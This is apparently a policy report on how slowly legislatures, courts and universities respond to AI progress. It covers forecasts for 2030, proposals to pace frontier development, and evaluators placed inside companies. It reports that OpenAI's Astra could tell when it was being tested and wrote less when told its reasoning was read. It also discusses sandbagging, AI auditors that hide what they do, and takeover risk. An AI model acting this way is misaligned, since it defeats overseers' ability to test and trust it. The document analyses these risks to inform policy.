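| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 months |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | 6 months |

These laws took effect faster than the EU's because they require less. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, they mainly require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which companies can do without waiting for technical standards. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls this the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The more demanding part of the Illinois law, a yearly independent audit, does not begin until 2028.

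During the year New York waited, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from about 153 to 174, almost as much as it had risen between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Several incidents of the kind such laws are meant to reveal also happened that year. New York didn't open its registration site for developers until November 2026. The law applies to companies with over $500 million in revenue, so the penalty for a first violation, up to $1 million, is at most 0.2% of a company's annual revenue.

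States were still adding rules that autumn. On 28 October New York's governor signed a law against harmful chatbot behaviour towards children, such as pretending to be a real person. Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) says it takes effect on 1 January, while The Paypers gives 1 June 2027. Earlier in October, eight states had sued OpenAI under existing consumer protection laws, so they did not need new legislation, though they still had to wait for a court to rule. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California published non-binding recommendations for broader safety laws on 18 November.

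### The White House accord

The federal government responded faster than most states, but without passing a law. On 29 September 2026, eleven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but nobody can enforce them in court. Tam's *United States* counts the accord among the administration's voluntary measures and notes that bills in Congress would make audits and incident reports compulsory.

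A law with the same content would have needed majorities in both houses of Congress, and opponents could have weakened or blocked it. Because the accord bypassed Congress, it gives regulators no new power. A company that ignores its promise risks bad publicity and perhaps a claim that it deceived its customers. The companies that signed had accepted the terms, so the accord provides little evidence of whether the government could have imposed terms they disliked.

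An agency can sometimes take legally binding action quickly if Congress has already given it the power. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on overseas data centres that rent restricted chips to Chinese AI developers. It is hard to judge how quickly the department acted, because officials may have been working on the rule for months. Congress had passed none of the main bills on frontier models by early December. Democrats won both houses in November, but the new Congress does not meet until January, and Lau and colleagues think states may still move faster.

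### Copyright cases in court

Some of the most important legal questions about AI were already obvious when ChatGPT appeared, including whether a company may train a model on copyrighted text without permission. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) reports that copyright owners had filed 105 lawsuits against AI companies by one recent count. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. By 15 May 2026, the case had more than 1,300 entries in its court record and was still far from a trial decision, which will probably be appealed.

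When the *Times* sued, GPT-4 was the leading model and no company sold a reasoning model. In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion. Over roughly the same months, the *Times* case went from docket entry 1,082, a request for some of Microsoft's records, to entry 1,266, an argument about how to question an expert witness.

Wilf-Townsend argues that this delay also affects how courts rule. A judge who ruled against AI training in 2023 would have hurt a young industry, but the same ruling now would threaten companies that much of the economy depends on. The law could support either ruling, so judges will probably avoid the more damaging one. If this is right, a court can be too slow even if it eventually decides, because the delay has already favoured one side. Delay can also discourage the use of AI, for example when a hospital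 avoids it because it can't tell who would be liable for a mistake.

Courts can move faster. Authors sued Anthropic in *Bartz v. Anthropic* in August 2024, and the judge ruled on the main questions ten months later. The case led to a $1.5 billion settlement over pirated copies of books, but the authors did not win on the question of training. In 2026 another judge quickly issued a preliminary injunction blocking the Defense Department's attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Courts can grant these temporary orders early because waiting would cause harm. Wilf-Townsend thinks judges could speed up ordinary AI cases too if they gave more weight to the harm caused by delay.

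### Universities

Universities can be slow to respond to AI, even though they don't need a legislature's permission to change their rules. In late August 2026, almost 45 months after ChatGPT's release, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published the final report of a committee on AI in teaching and research training. Blekhman (2026) says in *Universities are failing this AI moment* that the report took eight months to write, so most of the delay came before the committee started. Individual teachers made their own rules in the meantime.

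According to Blekhman, a biologist at the University of Chicago, the committee found that take-home essays and problem sets no longer measure what they once did, and that teachers and students increasingly suspect each other over AI. It wants the university to provide shared guidelines and permanent support, because individual teachers can't work out a policy from scratch.

If the time horizon of leading models doubles every four months, it grew fourfold while the committee was writing. Blekhman fears the recommendations may be out of date before MIT carries them out. That is a real risk for advice about particular products, but better models only strengthen the case against the unsupervised essay. Universities could have seen the problem with such essays in 2023.

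Universities have made individual decisions about AI faster than they have agreed on shared policies, and those decisions often conflict. The University of Chicago gave all its students and staff free access to Claude, while its core social science courses banned AI, phones and laptops for the coming year. California State University renewed a $39 million contract to give ChatGPT to almost half a million students, although 40% of its teachers forbid or discourage using it in class. In a 2026 survey of British undergraduates that Blekhman cites, 95% used AI in some form, but only about 37% agreed that their university encouraged it, and 36% disagreed. One office can buy or ban software, but people who teach very different subjects have to agree on a policy for when students should use it.

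### Which interval takes longest

Most of the delay in lawmaking falls between a law's proposal and the day its duties apply. The EU took 37 months to approve the AI Act. The duties for general-purpose models took another 14 months to apply, and the Commission had to wait 12 more for the power to enforce them. For most high-risk systems, the duties will apply at least 42 months after approval, a longer wait than the negotiation. Faster voting would not have been enough in Europe, because the standards and supervisors were not ready either. In the *Times* case, nearly all the delay lies before the decision, and at MIT the longest wait came before the university set up its committee.

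In the Medicare breach, by contrast, the security staff took four days to confirm the weakness once they saw the email, but the news took 84 days to reach them. As companies use more agents, more incidents will begin inside a developer's own systems. Officials can learn of these incidents only if the developer looks for them and reports them, or if the victim notices.

Some recent responses have been much quicker than the original AI Act. The EU approved its amendment in about seven months, though changing a few parts of a law is easier than writing one. The Commission sent its first requests within weeks of gaining its powers. In the American states, the time between a law's signing and its taking effect has shown no consistent trend, going from three months to twelve and then six.

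Counting only responses finished by December 2026 also makes recent ones look faster than they are. A response that began in January 2025 is counted only if it took less than two years, while one that began in April 2021 could have taken more than five. The slow responses of recent years are still under way, so their full length is unknown. Failed bills are never counted, although a problem that Congress leaves alone has waited longer than any that led to a law.

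A handful of well-known cases can't establish how fast institutions usually respond, because those cases drew attention for being unusually large, fast or embarrassing. The measured response time also depends on the starting date; for the AI Act, it is 63 months from one date and 44 from another. To estimate a general rate, a researcher would have to list all the AI problems that reached officials in a given year and follow each one, counting unresolved problems as delays that have not yet ended.

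## What each forecast would mean for institutions

If it moved at the pace of the EU AI Act, a law proposed in December 2026 would start to apply to developers of general-purpose models in March 2031. Its drafters would have to guess what those models will be able to do by then, and the forecasts differ widely on that.

### Four versions of 2030

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adopts four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and treats all of them as plausible.

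- If progress stalls, AI can do some tasks that take people hours, but it is unreliable and needs a lot of help. The precedent is the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off around 1960.
- If progress slows, AI is a useful assistant that still can't robustly learn new skills. Antibiotic discovery slowed in a similar way after the 1960s.
- If progress continues, AI works like an expert colleague and finishes many computer-based jobs that take a person a month. The precedent is the steady doubling of computing power on chips.
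- If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. DNA sequencing sped up like this between 2000 and 2020, as new methods arrived.

New algorithms contribute to both of the faster scenarios, and a lack of them is one possible cause of the stall, so a breakthrough is not a separate scenario.

The scenarios start from 2025, and parts of them are already out of date. The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from about 153 to 174 in the following year, so a stall beginning now would leave society with much stronger systems than the first scenario describes. The best time horizon in April 2026 was about 17 hours. It would reach a working month of 167 hours in early 2028 if it doubled every seven months, the old rate, or in spring 2027 if it doubled every four. Those dates are for test tasks at 50% success, and real work lags behind, but they suggest the third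 scenario no longer requires especially fast progress.

### How much warning each path gives

| Forecast | Warning | Most useful preparation | Costliest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady scaling | Years for general ability, much less for particular skills | Rules timed to the trend | Treating steady progress as slow |
| Plateau | Years for new abilities, perhaps weeks for new uses | Staff training, liability rules, better defences | Disbanding the teams that test models |
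| Breakthrough | Perhaps months after the first results | Emergency powers and versatile testers | Tying rules to the old method |
| Self-acceleration | Months, with the first signs inside companies | Access to company data and powers agreed in advance | Waiting for public proof |

Steady scaling gives the most warning, but a government that knows how capable the next model will be overall may still not know which skills the model will have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, for example, that models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

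Steady progress can outrun slow rules without any breakthrough, and officials who wait for a dramatic leap before they act may never see one. If the time horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about 156-fold in the 51 months between the AI Act's proposal and its first duties for model developers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a full day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

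During a plateau, adoption can outrun the rules instead. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, argues that today's models could still transform science, medicine and the economy. Purchases by AI agents rose 80-fold in three months of 2026, though from a tiny base, according to thezvi. That growth, a doubling about every two weeks, could continue for a while even if no better model appeared. Hospitals would have more time, since the delay between human-level accuracy in medical research and widespread use is three to five years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

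A plateau at the leading companies also would not stop other developers from catching up. If algorithms keep improving at the top of the estimated range, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that by 2030 developers could match a given model with a tenth to a hundredth of the computation. Many more groups could then build a model with today's hacking skills. A government that disbanded its testing team because of the plateau would struggle to deal with these models, and would struggle more if progress restarted.

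A breakthrough gives the least warning, so most useful preparation is general. Officials need people who can test an unfamiliar system, a way to hear about incidents, and the legal power to act in an emergency. They may still have some time after the first results, since most of the gains from reasoning came in the months after the first reasoning models appeared. A law that defines dangerous models by the size of their training run could fail to cover models built with the new method.

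If AI progress accelerates itself, institutions get less warning as the process continues, and company staff see the signs first. In a pilot study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024, and superforecasters gave 8%. Those estimates predate METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. If institutions don't have the necessary powers and staff before such a period begins, a legislature is unlikely to provide them in time.

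Preparing only for the fastest forecast would also be a mistake. In a post on forecasts made after METR's assessment, thezvi argues that a plan should allow for superintelligence arriving in 2027 but still work if nothing decisive happens that year. A government that used up all its political support on emergency measures in 2027 might have none left in 2030. The easiest precautions, such as hiring testers and agreeing on powers in advance, would be useful whichever forecast proves right.

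### Proposals to slow AI

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the technology and rules countries would need to slow AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi reprints the letter and stresses that the signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. People who disagree about when the danger will come could therefore sign the same letter.

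Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks today's models are good enough for that research, and that even "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps: placing outside evaluators inside every leading company, coordinating among companies in democracies, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Training would continue, but companies would take longer to make each model safe.

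An extra year or two would help safety researchers more than legislators. The EU took 37 months to approve the AI Act, though it later amended the law in about seven months.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, asked for a pause that same month. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) summarises his request as a pause in frontier algorithmic progress until security and methods of control are ready.

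Christiano wants to stop early because he thinks stopping late would be much harder. If a company built a very powerful system and held it back, someone might steal it or the techniques behind it. He also does not expect a natural plateau to solve the problem. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as saying there is "really no evidence" that progress will slow within four years. In the lectures reprinted as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, though he says any such number is a subjective opinion.

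### What a speed limit could act on

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes how a government could enforce a slowdown. The simplest version is a pause, in which companies may use their chips only to serve outside customers. A milder version would reserve 70% of the chips for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the safety work because regulators can't easily tell it from other research. This would discourage them from hiding capability research in that share, since competitors could use the published results.

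The group assumes that published safety work would help capabilities as much as another 5% of the chips would. If a company had previously spent 60% of its computation on capability research, its effective share would fall to 10%. Under Karthik Tadepalli's formula, with labour unchanged, that research would slow to about 45% of its old pace. It would probably slow more, because AIs that do research also need chips.

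A third approach would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. If models gain 14 ECI points a year, companies would be doing that research with a model about 10 points behind the best one. At twice that pace, the gap would be 21 points. The rule would therefore restrict companies most when progress was fastest, and people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development should expect it to be a small burden. But auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

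The group's preferred system, once assessors are ready, is a limit on risk itself. In its example, three companies each incur an average 1% risk of irreversible AI takeover every month, for a total risk of about 40% over 17 months. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. If slower development stretched the dangerous period to 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60%, so regulators would have to tighten it as they slowed progress. A risk limit would also be easier to manipulate than a rule about chips. The group admits that the assessments would be judgement calls, and that a company could pressure the assessors or a government could abuse the process to punish a company it disliked.

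### Pretraining error as a shared limit

Jakub Pachocki's proposal for OpenAI uses pretraining error, or log-perplexity, instead. Developers would agree not to go below a certain error until they reached a safety milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit and milestone. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but can't say which abilities. If error keeps falling at its 2026 rate, models could reach that range within months, so developers would have to agree on the first limit quickly. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki proposed no number or date for that limit.

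A limit on error would catch progress that a limit based on counting chips would miss, because a more efficient training method lowers a model's error even if the company uses no more computation.

But Mint's *Explained* lists weaknesses that Pachocki admits, including a severe one, which is that the measure misses the gains from written-out reasoning. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed most of the progress that OpenAI made up to GPT-5.2. Pachocki also proposes using other measurements, and any limit would have to rely heavily on them.

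Nobody knows the lowest possible error either. Near that minimum, a small drop in error could mean a large gain in ability, so evenly spaced limits would allow larger and larger gains. Comparing companies is also difficult, though Microsoft has already scored one of its models on OpenAI's sample. Companies usually want their models to look as strong as possible on tests, but a binding limit would give them a new reason to cheat by making their models look weak.

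### Objections to slowing down

Slowing AI development could delay medical cures. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a year's delay would mean that some patients die who could have been cured. Those who favour slowing reply that researchers could keep using existing models, and that an AI disaster would do far more harm than a delay. How people weigh these arguments depends on how likely they think a disaster is, so those who expect AI progress to plateau have little reason to accept a delay.

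Others doubt that anyone could enforce a slowdown. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them could make matters worse, because outsiders would know even less about the strongest systems. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could require a slowdown today, but a reader replied to its post that no law allows this and that passing one would take too long. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with the government's export controls. The government would find it harder to stop a company from training a model in private.

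The most common political objection to slowing down is that it would help China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models and methods. A slowdown by the United States alone could therefore provide about a year of extra time at most. The group adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so racing ahead might give China better models to steal. The group wants a slowdown, and an error of a few months in its estimates would matter.

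An international agreement could give institutions much more time, but each side suspects the other. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly. Amodei does want to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, so the suspicion has some basis. Even if countries reached an agreement, they would keep accumulating chips while it lasted, which the AI Futures Project calls "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, they could use all of those chips at once and cause the sudden jump that the slowdown was meant to prevent.

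Some critics object to who is proposing the slowdown. Anthropic leads the industry and was preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote his first essay, so a general slowdown might protect its position. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi, who wants more caution than Amodei does, complains that Anthropic's own racing encourages others to race. Both criticisms are reasons to have someone outside the companies set the limits, though neither shows that the proposals are wrong.

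### Rules that take effect when AI reaches a threshold

The other group of proposals would make institutions faster. Legislators can pass a rule in advance that applies only once a model reaches a measured level of ability, so the slow debate happens before the rule is needed. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal of this kind, would have developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. Its four versions range from a voluntary promise backed by public pressure to a legal duty.

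The threshold has to be low enough to leave time for the response. Suppose a harmful project takes a skilled person 200 hours, and companies need 12 months to install safeguards after the rule takes effect. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, the threshold has to be about 61 hours. If it doubles every four months, the threshold falls to 25 hours, and the rule will restrict many harmless models. If companies had prepared the safeguards in advance and needed only one month, the threshold could be about 170 hours even at that faster pace. A sudden jump in capability could still defeat the rule. The first reasoning models were about ten months ahead of the earlier trend on the ECI, and a jump of that size would use up most of a 12-month margin.

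Another weakness of voluntary thresholds is that each company's promise can depend on the least careful company. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protection. A law avoids this problem within one country if the legislature passes it in time.

### Expiry dates and delegated standards

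Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticises Amodei's earlier preference for starting with transparency laws and adding stricter ones as evidence grows. California took almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass a fairly light transparency law, while Amodei expected powerful AI within one or two years. But the article accepts that laws are hard to undo, which is a good reason to be careful with strict ones.

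An expiry date reduces this problem. Legislators can adopt a strict rule on weaker evidence if the rule lapses after two years unless renewed, because a mistaken rule would end by default. But opponents then only have to block the renewal, perhaps just as the rule becomes necessary. Legislators may also renew an outdated rule without reading it.

A review date keeps the rule in force but requires someone to update it. This is especially useful for thresholds based on computation. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, then after three years a developer can match a model that was at the threshold using 1/27 of the computation. A yearly review would keep the drift to about threefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the rate could be from twofold to sixfold, so regulators would have to measure it rather than write a fixed adjustment into the law.

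Legislators can also set a goal and let a specialist body write the technical standard, which the body can revise without a new vote. For example, a law could require companies to protect powerful models from theft and leave the details to security experts. This works only if the experts finish the standards on time. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems partly because the standards were late. Many of the people who understand the subject also work for AI companies, and they may write standards that suit their employers.

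### Evaluators inside the companies

Several of these proposals depend on someone checking what companies do in private. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have roughly the access of an employee, and would report incidents and examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its own rules. In the Medicare case, an embedded evaluator might have told Australia about the breach soon after OpenAI recorded it, instead of 29 days later.

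Access is of limited use if evaluators can't publish what they find. Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from METR's public report. The White House accord promises outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it. Evaluators who need a company's permission also have a reason not to offend it. A law could fix these problems by guaranteeing access and requiring that serious findings go to a regulator.

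Even a fully independent evaluator may be unable to tell whether a model is safe. Rodriguez describes how researchers testing OpenAI's Astra found that the model could tell it was in a test around half the time, and that it wrote much less when told that someone was reading its written reasoning. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A regulator would need to decide beforehand whether an inconclusive result permits release. Allowing release would let through models that hide their behaviour, but forbidding it could make companies wait a long time for tests that haven't been invented yet.

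Regulators could use AI to do some of the checking. A small team can't read the records of everything thousands of agents do inside a company, but other AI systems could search them for forbidden training or signs that the company had deliberately made a model perform badly. The AI Futures Project notes that this could also protect trade secrets, because an inspector can erase an AI auditor's memory afterwards. However, a regulator that rents its auditor from the company under inspection has to trust that company's model. Christiano expects people to depend increasingly on AI to review other AI as the research becomes too hard to follow, and warns that the systems under review may be good at hiding what they do. Regulators could guard against this by using auditors from several developers and planting known violations to see which they catch.
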